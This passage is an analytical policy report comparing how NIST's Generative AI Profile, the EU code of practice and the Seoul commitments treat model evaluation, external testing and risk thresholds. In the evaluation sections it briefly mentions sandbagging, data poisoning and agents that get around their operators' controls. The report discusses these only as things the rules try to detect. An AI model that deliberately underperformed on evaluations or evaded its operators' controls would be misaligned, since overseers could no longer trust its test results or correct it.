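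The loss of the minimum set matters more than the number of actions. Under the draft, foundational actions were to be "considered as the minimum set of actions to be taken", according to a comment from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). About three-quarters of the draft's actions were labelled foundational. In the final text, every action is only "suggested", so NIST expressly allows organisations to skip actions that would have been part of its own minimum under the draft.

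The passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons changed less. The draft and the final text both relied on research that found language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. The final text links to studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND. It limits the conclusion to the best models available at the time of the research, and adds that attackers would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure.

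NIST broadened the passage slightly, because the new name and definition cover help with designing a weapon as well as access to information. But it also made the advice milder. The draft said that the ability of AI tools to help plan such attacks should be "carefully monitored". The final text says only that "ongoing assessments of this risk would be enhanced by monitoring". The draft also warned that specialised tools for chemical and biological design might threaten society or national security, while the final text says it will be important to assess whether people could use them for harm.

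NIST seems to have made some changes in a hurry. It renamed the risk "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" to "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", but the old name still appears in a footnote of the published profile.

### Whose comments does the final text match?

NIST lists about 80 submissions on the draft profile, and roughly three-quarters of them arrived on the last day. The submitters included developers such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as trade associations, universities, hospitals and defence contractors. Google and Anthropic are not on the list. The safety research groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR AI also commented, as did civil society organisations including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Knowledge and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

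SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, made several requests that match the final text:

- It objected to treating all 315 foundational actions as necessary for every system and organisation. It also asked NIST to present third-party audits as suggestions. NIST dropped the foundational label altogether, which went further than SIIA had asked.
- It wanted NIST to take account of how systems differ, and listed their architecture, training mechanism, training libraries and applications as examples. The final text names all four among the characteristics that affect a system's risks, and allows organisations to tailor their measurements accordingly.
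- It asked NIST to connect the twelve risks to the "trustworthy AI characteristics" in the parent framework, such as safety and privacy. The final profile names the relevant characteristics under each risk.

The second match is the most striking because the wording is so similar. But NIST kept its separate list of risks, although SIIA had suggested fitting them into the parent framework's scheme. SIIA also thought the technology for tracing AI-generated content was too immature for so many recommended actions, yet content provenance remained one of the profile's four main topics.

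SIIA may not have caused even the changes that match its letter, because with so many commenters, others may well have raised the same points. SIIA also belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium and wrote that it was pleased to take part in developing the profile there, so it had other chances to persuade NIST. The posted comments show what people asked for, but not why NIST accepted or rejected a request.

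The clearest test of the safety groups' influence is whether the profile covers the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, a central concern of several groups that commented, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Conjecture and Control AI. The final text leaves it out, along with other risks that NIST considered speculative. The final list of risks does include data privacy and harmful bias, the main concerns of the privacy and fair housing groups, but both were already in the draft, so their inclusion isn't evidence that these groups' comments changed anything.

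### Two companion documents

NIST wrote a second profile on the same timetable. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A) adapts NIST's general guide to secure software. It recommends, for example, that developers check training data for signs of "poisoning", in which an attacker plants data to make a model misbehave. NIST held an online workshop in January 2024 before writing the draft.

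NIST (2024) lists only about 25 submissions on this document, including comments from Google, OpenAI and many security companies. The document covers how to build a model securely, not whether the finished model is safe to release, so it needs fewer judgements about society and can rely on established engineering practice.

The AI Safety Institute's guidelines on misuse, numbered AI 800-1, resemble the EU code and the Seoul commitments more closely. They are for developers of "dual-use" foundation models, which people can use for good or harm. The institute published the first draft on 26 July 2024, the same day as the Generative AI Profile. The draft proposed seven approaches to stop people from using models to develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or create sexual images of children, among other harms.

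After a comment period that ended on 9 September, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. According to a copy of the official notice on FR Tracker, the institute had made changes in response to comments and added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. Each appendix dealt with one kind of danger, so it could be more specific than the main text. The public had until 15 March to comment again (NIST, 2025).

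Groups with different aims said the second draft reflected their advice. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured stricter safety rules, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines across a model's life. Both groups could be right, since they may have asked for different things, but each also had reason to tell its supporters that its work had succeeded.

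SIIA had asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where developers did not yet have technical guidance for carrying them out. The label would have kept demanding practices in the text while excusing companies from following them for now. Civil society groups also took part, including CDT (2025), which commented on the second draft. The extra round let all of them object to revised wording, an opportunity that commenters on the Generative AI Profile never had.

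### What can an unsigned catalogue demand?

A document written for every user of generative AI can't easily set precise duties for a few developers. SIIA pointed out that a company using someone else's model may be unable to document its training data, while a designer may be unable to monitor a system once another company deploys it. NIST tried to set a minimum for all these organisations with its foundational actions. Carrying out more than 315 actions would have been a heavy burden for a small business, but a minimum that such a business could meet would require little of OpenAI.

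A profile also cannot set binding deadlines or require a developer to send its results to a regulator. It can offer organisations a common vocabulary and a set of practices to choose from. A hospital buying a chatbot can make some of these practices binding by copying them into its contract with the supplier. If NIST had kept the minimum set, the hospital could have asked for that, but now it has to know which of the 200 suggestions matter.

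NIST did not need any company's signature, so developers could not threaten to withhold one, as Meta did with the EU code. The profile still became milder between the draft and the final version. An agency that wants organisations to adopt its guidance voluntarily has its own reasons to make it shorter and less demanding, and commenters may have persuaded NIST that the draft was impractical. Softer wording in a voluntary text is therefore weak evidence that companies used a threat to get it.

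### What happened after the change of administration?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. In a copy from that month, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) still described the profile as partly a response to the order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that explanation from the page but still listed the profile. The profile itself had not changed. The official file that NIST offered on 23 June 2026 still credited Biden's order and included disinformation, harmful bias and environmental damage among its risks.

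These risks overlap with the subjects the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove from the parent framework. NIST may therefore revise the profile too, although the instruction mentions only the framework. NIST says it was still revising the framework in August 2026.

The AI Safety Institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its aims included spreading the use of American AI, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China, according to a March briefing (NIST, 2026). The centre also had agreements with three frontier developers that gave it access to models before and after release and kept the results confidential.

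In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that it was removed because of sensitivities within the White House. Testing under private agreements gives the government information that a published catalogue cannot provide, but outsiders can't read or comment on the terms as they could with the 2024 drafts.

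Secondary sources disagree about what happened to the misuse guidelines. BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* describes AI 800-1 as a final guide released in mid-2025, but NIST's own pages do not support this. The second draft is the last item about the guidelines in the centre's news list, which NIST had updated to cover November 2026. The March 2026 briefing mentions the newer AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, but not 800-1. The guidelines therefore seem never to have gone beyond the second draft, though NIST has not announced that it abandoned them.

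Since late September 2026, NIST has followed the administration in calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, has the new name but still links to the AI Risk Management Framework. A document that uses the new term is not necessarily about frontier models.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | all users of generative AI | final, July 2024 |
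| AI 800-1 | misuse of dual-use models | second draft, January 2025 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | AI in services such as energy supply | concept note, April 2026 |
| Cyber SI Profile | cybersecurity and AI | NIST is reviewing comments |
| SP 2400-801 | measuring how much AI helps people with a task | first draft, November 2026 |
| Key practices on incidents | AI agents that exceed their instructions | published October 2026 |

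None of the newer profiles covers how frontier developers should manage severe risks from their models. The one on critical infrastructure is for infrastructure operators. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* will help organisations secure their AI systems, protect themselves against attacks that use AI, and use AI in their defence.

NIST has instead addressed those developers in other kinds of document. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It covers agents that take significant actions without instruction and get around their operators' controls, a risk the 2024 profile does not list.

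NIST may publish more guidance for these developers. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists new resources for model developers as a possible next step. The draft SP 2400-801 addresses how to measure "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI model, which was also the question behind the weapons passage of 2024. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

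## Why are the evaluation provisions stronger in some texts than in others?

The EU code has the strongest evaluation provisions of the three texts. It specifies who should test a model, how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities, and when outsiders must test it too. The Seoul commitments and the NIST profile also call for evaluations but leave most of these decisions to the company.

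### The three texts side by side

| Question | EU code, final version | Seoul commitments | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | a qualified team, plus independent outsiders | the company | any organisation that chooses to |
| How hard must they try? | at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model | no standard | no standard |
| When? | fully before release, with lighter tests earlier | before deployment, and during training "as appropriate" | periodically, under a plan made before development |
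| Who checks from outside? | outside evaluators and the AI Office | outsiders, "if at all" | outside evaluators, as a suggestion |
| What are the exceptions? | "similarly safe" models, or no qualified evaluator available | whatever the company considers inappropriate | every action is optional |

A dangerous model can look safe if evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if it could answer them, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Evaluators therefore use "elicitation", which means trying to get a model's best possible performance. They may rewrite their prompts, give the model tools, train it further or switch off its safeguards.

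Under the Seoul commitments, companies consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The companies affirm red-teaming as a best practice, but the numbered commitments do not make it a firm duty. The need to win 16 signatures may also explain this loose wording, but again there is no direct evidence.

The NIST profile is more specific than the Seoul text in places. It suggests that organisations make a test plan before developing highly capable models, and check periodically whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also suggests that the people who do the red-teaming should not be developing the same model. The profile probably has so much advice on testing because testing was one of the working group's four topics.

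### How the EU testing rules changed

Article 55 requires evaluations that use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not define this phrase, so the chairs had to decide what it meant.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked for "best-in-class" evaluations that fully elicit a model's abilities. Companies would test at regular milestones during training, for example after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's safety framework already used that interval, so the chairs probably borrowed it. They left scientific rigour undefined and asked participants how to define it.

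In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art", which they defined as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. For the most severe risks, companies would put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety. One performance indicator set the target for elicitation at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project. Another called for half of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier to have been reproduced.

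*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German lobby register, argued that the targets for engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests. This is a fair objection, since a company that found a faster way to test would appear to be trying less hard. The third draft dropped the targets, but it also dropped every other performance indicator, so their removal is weak evidence that this objection persuaded the chairs.

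The final chapter, published by the European Commission, requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This standard is harder to measure than a number of hours, but a company could spend the hours without learning much about the danger.

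The rules on timing became looser. The second draft suggested a milestone at every two- to fourfold increase in compute, whereas the final code lets each company choose when to run lighter tests, which may be automated and need not meet the full standard. The second draft also required companies to assess risks before using a model internally. The final code requires, at a minimum, a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Torchio and Goodger criticise the lack of measures for unreleased models.

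Companies did not win every argument about testing. Industry papers on both the second and third drafts asked the chairs to leave out tests of a model as part of a larger system, such as when it is connected to a web browser. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also unsigned and from the same register, argued that the AI Act already regulates such systems separately. The final code still requires providers to test a model with the tools it is likely to be used with, but only for uses they are planning or considering, or know of from similar models.

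The separate working group on risk assessment probably helps explain the technical detail in the evaluation provisions. In the second draft, the commitment on collecting evidence about risks runs to about eight pages and twelve measures, while the one on serious incidents runs to about two pages. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also credits the group's chair, Matthias Samwald, with good work on evaluations. But this evidence is circumstantial. Oliver and colleagues wrote that most changes to this part were responses to requests to define key terms, and a group with a broader mandate could have made those changes too.

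### Who may test, and with what access?

The final code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. A team testing for biological weapons risk would thus need people who understand both biology and AI models. The code lists three indications of suitable expertise:

- a PhD, peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
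- having developed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method for the risk
- three years of work in a relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new

Teams must also have enough information, time, computing power and engineering support. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

Evaluators' access to the model must be adequate for the risk and the test. Where relevant, this access includes the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the public version's answers may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to show it.

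These rules are firmer than the second draft's, which committed companies only to "working towards" deeper access for more evaluators, after weighing the security risks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected to the emphasis on deep access and to qualifications such as a PhD. It pointed out that no agreed standards existed for judging evaluators, and that strict criteria could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. The final text keeps both, but it makes access depend on what is relevant to the test and treats a PhD as only one sign of expertise.

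Different rules apply to outside researchers after a model's release. According to Oliver and colleagues, few respondents objected to the first draft's provisions for testing by these researchers. The second draft added details, including "secure and non-restrictive access" for outside assessors. In response, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* said that companies gave access only to selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It suggested relying more on alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

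The final code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Companies must also provide access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Companies choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish, so researchers can apply for access but have no right to it.

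Evaluation organisations may have asked for some of these rules, but the chairs' published explanations do not separate their requests from those of other participants. METR, which runs evaluations, wrote a template safety framework based on the code, with sections on qualified teams, adequate resources and independent assessors (METR, 2025). METR evidently found the rules detailed enough to build on, though this does not show that it had proposed them.

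### External evaluation before release

Outside testing before release is the clearest case in which the code goes further than the AI Act. Recital 114 of the Act lets providers test their models internally or externally, as appropriate. The Act therefore explains why the code requires evaluations, but not why it requires outsiders to carry out some of them.

| Version | External evaluation before release | Safety report to the AI Office |
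|---|---|---|
| First draft | "sufficient independent expert testing" | before the decision it concerns |
| Second draft | required only for certain risks | by release, ideally two weeks earlier |
| Third draft | required, with exceptions | by release, plus early information about the model |
| Final code | required, with two exceptions | by release, with a short delay possible |

The first draft suggested that the AI Office and other outside evaluators could do the testing. It listed no exceptions, but the chairs were evidently considering some, because they asked when external assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

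Some participants wanted stricter rules in the second draft, and others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Oliver and colleagues report that providers in particular objected that there were still few suitable assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could become a system of approval before release. Other stakeholders strongly favoured mandatory testing. All sides wanted to know who would count as a suitable assessor.

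Under the chairs' compromise, a company would need an outside assessment of a risk if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' recommendations, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

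Commentators disagreed about whether the third draft was stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. The legal information service LexisNexis (2025) wrote in a headline that the draft "narrows third-party evaluations", with a grace period until November 2025. Both could be right if the draft exempted more models but left companies less freedom to decide which ones qualified.

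Some industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* recommended that the chairs make them optional. Under the second draft, a company could be required to get an external assessment if its model posed additional risks or if the company lacked expertise. The paper proposed that the code only encourage an assessment, and only when both conditions applied and a qualified assessor was available. Companies with large safety teams would rarely have met all three conditions.

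The industry's best argument was that going beyond the Act would be unfair to signatories by putting them at a disadvantage, as Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, warned. A signatory had to find and support outside evaluators, while a company that refused to sign could argue that internal tests were enough. But a company has an interest in concluding that its own model is safe. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

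The final code still requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own team, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe" with regard to that risk. The second applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

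To qualify, external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. If they need access to confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. It must include any available reports from the evaluators in its safety report, or explain why it used no external evaluators.

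The final duty is narrower than some earlier versions in one respect. It covers only tests of the model, while the first draft said that outside experts might also review a company's safeguards, framework and safety report. An external evaluator might find that a model helps people plan cyberattacks, but the company does not have to ask that evaluator whether its safeguards are good enough.

The chairs could write rules without consensus, which probably helped the outside testing requirement survive. Providers had objected to it since the first draft, and the chairs recorded their objections but did not make it voluntary. This is good evidence that companies could not veto the requirement, but weaker evidence that the chairs' independence was decisive, because civil society also demanded outside testing and the AI Office was willing to approve the result.

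Having a separate working group on risk assessment explains less of the difference. In the first two drafts, external assessment, the strongest outside check, appeared among the governance measures, which were Working Group 4's responsibility. The chairs only later moved it in with the other evaluation rules. The risk assessment group may have contributed to it but was not formally in charge of it.

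### The exception for similarly safe models

A company that makes a small update to a model may learn little by repeating every external test. The exception for similar models is meant to avoid this repetition, but it could also let companies escape the external testing requirement by declaring that a new model is much like an old one.

The second draft defined similarity loosely. Two models were similar if their design, training, abilities, safeguards and use matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect very similar risks. Companies could compare their model with any other on the EU market, including a competitor's, and could ask the AI Office if they were unsure.

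The third draft introduced the terms "safe-originator model" and "safely derived model". Hugging Face welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work on derived models, while Project DISCO mentioned the new terms when it complained that the draft was unclear.

Under the final code, the company first needs a reference model that either was on the market before the chapter was published or has gone through the code's full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about how the model works, so it will usually have to choose one of its own models. There must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

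The company then compares the two models one risk at a time. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur or score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It must also have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk. A model could therefore be exempt from external tests for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

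Torchio and Goodger expect the exception to matter less than critics fear, because companies want each new model to stand out from earlier ones. This is plausible for the most capable models, which companies sell on their new abilities, but less so for cheaper or faster versions, which can attract customers without scoring higher on any benchmark. The exception can also carry earlier gaps in testing over to new models, since a reference model released before July 2025 may never have been externally evaluated.

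The final exception lets companies avoid repeating expensive tests, but it also gives critics stricter conditions than those in the second draft. That suggests a compromise, though no published comment shows who proposed the final conditions.

### When does the AI Office see the results?

In the first draft, companies would send the AI Office their safety reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", particularly before releasing a new model. Each report had to be the one the company used internally to make its decision. The AI Office could have read the evidence and raised concerns while the company was still deciding.

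The second draft moved the report's deadline to the release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. Oliver and colleagues attributed the change to providers' worry that an earlier deadline might suggest they needed approval. This was a change of substance, since the first draft had clearly set an earlier deadline, but the chairs said they had "clarified" that the report was due at release, "not before".

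The chairs also dropped the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report the company used internally. Some respondents had said it was onerous and could harm internal decision-making. For example, a legal department might require strict approval before staff could research a risk, because the AI Office would later read what they wrote.

The change in the deadline is some of the best evidence that providers influenced the EU code. The chairs said that providers had objected, described their concern and said they had changed the clause to address it. But they did not say where providers had raised it. It could have come through the written survey, so the change does not show that the provider workshops made a difference.

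The third draft also gave the AI Office an earlier look at models. According to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a company would have to send information about a model within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that the model would pose systemic risk. The information would include forecasts of the model's abilities, its potential risks and the company's plans for dealing with them. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's mechanism for sharing information before release but wanted it to be more robust.

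The industry paper asked the chairs to remove this requirement. It argued that most companies would have to report before training finished, when the information would be incomplete and misleading. An early forecast, though it can be wrong, would have let the AI Office ask about a missing test while there was still time to run it.

The final code drops this early report on each model. The change matches the industry's request, but the chairs made it in the closed last round and did not explain it, so it is weaker evidence of provider influence than the change in the second draft.

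Companies must now send the full report by the time they release the model. They may take up to 15 more business days if they promptly provide an interim report and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. Torchio and Goodger warn that regulators may learn about dangerous new abilities too late, and want companies to share interim reports before release. Under the current code, outside evaluators may find a problem weeks before release, but the company does not have to send the evaluators' report to the AI Office until the model is released.

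## Who decides how much risk is too much?

Under all three texts, a developer should add safeguards or stop when a model becomes too risky, but none of them specifies how much risk is too much. The EU code's drafters gradually narrowed what companies may measure, but still left each company to decide how much risk it would accept.

### What a threshold has to settle

Anyone who writes a threshold must choose what to measure. It can be a capability, such as whether a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help. Testers can check this before release, but the result doesn't show how many people would use the ability to do harm. A threshold can also be a likelihood, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model contributes to a major cyberattack. This is closer to what the public cares about, but the figure depends on guesses about attackers and defences. A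 third option is the size of the harm, such as €100 million in damage. This also requires a forecast, because a company that waited to see the damage would act too late.

Someone must also set the limit on risk. The developer usually knows the model best but earns money by releasing it. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest but has less information. A code can be strict about how risk is measured and still let developers choose their own limits. Suppose a law required all drivers to measure their speed in kilometres per hour but let each driver choose a speed limit. The police could easily tell when drivers had broken their own limits, but reckless drivers would rarely break theirs because they would set them high.

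A company that crosses a risk threshold must add safeguards if the threshold describes the risk before safeguards, but must stop if it describes the risk that remains with them in place.

### "Intolerable" risk and "risk tolerance"

The Seoul commitments use one threshold for both purposes. In AGORA's copy, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and continue only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. The text doesn't specify who decides that a risk is intolerable, but in practice the company does, since it sets its own thresholds. "Trusted actors", including the home government "as appropriate", should have some input. The company should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk.

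A closing note lets companies define the threshold using capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The main limit is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Under NIST's parent framework, each organisation determines and documents its own "risk tolerance", meaning how much risk it is prepared to accept, and then decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. But NIST also advises that work "should cease in a safe manner" if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, a passage quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). NIST sets these conditions rather than leaving them to the company, so its text is more specific on this point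 than the Seoul commitments. The text is only advice, however, and the passage does not define "catastrophic".

Barrett and colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's framework for developers of the largest models. Their guidance includes setting thresholds "to prevent unacceptable risks" among the minimum steps for anyone using it. NIST had dropped the minimum set of actions from its own Generative AI Profile six months earlier. The Berkeley guidance is firmer than NIST's profile but has even less authority.

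### How the EU wording changed

| Version | What the tiers measure | Name for too much risk | Who sets the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | severity of capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | "intolerable" | the company |
| Second draft | capabilities, scenarios, expected harm or use | "unacceptable" | the company, following any AI Office guidance |
| Third draft | the company's own acceptance criteria | unacceptable | the company |
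| Final code | capabilities, plus other measures if the company wishes | not "acceptable" | the company, which must justify its choice |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have companies sort sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one tier for risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The chairs asked participants what the tiers should be and whether there was "a nascent standard or a consensus forming". They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since risk combines severity with probability.

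In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues settled the question about the word by renaming the levels "risk tiers", but they left the question about consensus open. In their note on the changes, they mention confusion about the framework's scope and structure but do not report whether participants thought a consensus existed. The draft allowed for one to develop by having companies define their tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and follow AI Office guidance where available, including on the unacceptable level of risk.

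This was the closest any version came to taking the decision away from companies. The AI Office could have set a common limit on acceptable risk by publishing guidance, although it was not obliged to.

Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company would compare its model with its "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria" to "inform" its decision on whether to go ahead. According to Lexis+, companies would define these criteria themselves and separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers. Digital Policy Alert (2025) adds that they would have to document procedures for suspending development or deployment if risks remained unresolved. Hugging Face welcomed the measure because it would make release decisions more transparent, though transparency would not prevent a company from setting a lax threshold.

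The final text is stricter about what companies must do after the comparison. In the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, companies "will only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A company can use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but not for the four risks that every provider must assess. The company must also judge whether the model's overall risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for uncertainty.

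Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The template framework by METR (2025) has separate sections for these estimates and for risk acceptance. If many companies use it, their frameworks may be easier to compare than the code requires.

The final measure on tiers no longer mentions a comparable scale or AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk. Under a general clause, companies should still interpret the chapter in line with any guidance on the AI Act, so the AI Office could return to the subject. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria companies use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable".

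Two other changes made the company's own risk threshold matter more. The first draft let a company specify that it could continue past its own stopping point if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. The final measure on whether to proceed does not include this exception, although a company could still consider benefits when writing its criteria. The third draft also committed companies to reduce risks to acceptable levels and then "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final commitment on safety measures requires only acceptable risk, so a company with a lenient threshold has less reason to reduce risk further.

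According to CSET, the main benefit is that companies choose in advance how much risk to accept, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. The final text only partly supports this. A company may update its framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version. The chapter sets no waiting period between such an update and a release, so a company could relax a tier shortly before releasing a model, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

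### What the EU drafters took from Seoul

The first draft names the Seoul commitments among its sources, and the AI Act told the drafters to take international approaches into account. Several passages are similar:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Too much risk | "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated | "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" (first draft) |
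| Commercial secrets | may stay private if the harm is "disproportionate to the societal benefit" | the same phrase (first draft) |
| Influence of outsiders | explain how they are involved, "if at all" | describe "whether and, if so, by what process" (final code) |
| Going ahead | only if remaining risk is below the thresholds | only if the risks are acceptable (final code) |

The passage on commercial secrets is almost certainly a direct copy, because the two texts share twelve consecutive words. The other similarities are weaker evidence of copying, since both sets of drafters could have taken the ideas from companies' existing safety frameworks.

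The phrase "absent appropriate safeguards" may have another source. A day after the companies' announcement at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers there issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which refers to risks that would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". The EU drafters may have combined the companies' word "intolerable" with the ministers' phrasing.

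The final EU code kept little of the wording borrowed from the Seoul commitments. The drafters changed "intolerable" to "unacceptable" in December 2024. The final code is also more lenient than Seoul in one respect, because it lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from their public summaries without weighing this against the benefit to society of disclosing it. But it kept the basic arrangement, in which each company writes its own risk threshold and compares its models with it. The EU drafters were free to set a common threshold, but starting from a text that worked this way may have made that harder.

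The clause on outsiders became much weaker between the first draft and the final text. Under the first draft, each company's framework would specify when decisions needed input or "authorisation from external actors", possibly including the AI Office. Under the final text, a company only has to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence its decisions, apart from the results of external evaluations, so it could comply by saying that they do not.

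### A novice, a model and a cyberattack

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a trial in which 40 people with no training in computer security try to break into a copy of a mid-sized firm's network. Twelve of the 20 who use the company's new model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who have only a search engine.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company compares a model's test results with its own threshold. If the threshold is "helps a novice break into an ordinary company network" and the tests show that the model does this, the model has crossed it. The company then follows the process it set out in advance, for example by training the model to refuse such requests and by blocking suspicious accounts. It assesses the remaining risk and releases the model only if that risk is below the threshold.

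A rival developer whose model got the same result might have set its threshold at the ability to shut down a power grid without human help. Its model would not have reached that threshold, so the rival could release it without adding safeguards. Researchers, journalists and the home government could criticise the threshold, but the commitments give none of them the power to change it.

Under the final EU code, the company would have to do more:

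1. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, because they are among the four risks every provider must assess.
2. It tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, for example because attackers may get around the model's refusals.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
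5. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable and the conditions under which this would no longer be true. If the full report comes later, the company must still provide these two items without delay in an interim report.

The rival's power-grid threshold would be harder to defend here. The code's description of the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is what the trial found. The rival would have to justify why its tiers still kept the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could object that the tiers were not "appropriate", a term the code defines.

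The AI Office could make this objection before release. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and share it with the Office within five business days of approval, which leaves the Office at least about a week before release. However, the Office may not see the full trial results until the release or shortly afterwards. The code doesn't let the Office veto a tier, but the Commission can act if it believes the company has breached the AI Act.

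A company following NIST's guidance would compare the result with its documented risk tolerance and decide whether to proceed. If it considered the risk catastrophic, it should stop. It has no duty to tell anyone what it decided, so its own staff and customers are in the best position to object. A bank that wanted to buy the model could, for example, require the company to disclose its risk tolerance as a condition of the contract.

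### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU also planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. According to the summit statement, they had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit in February 2025.

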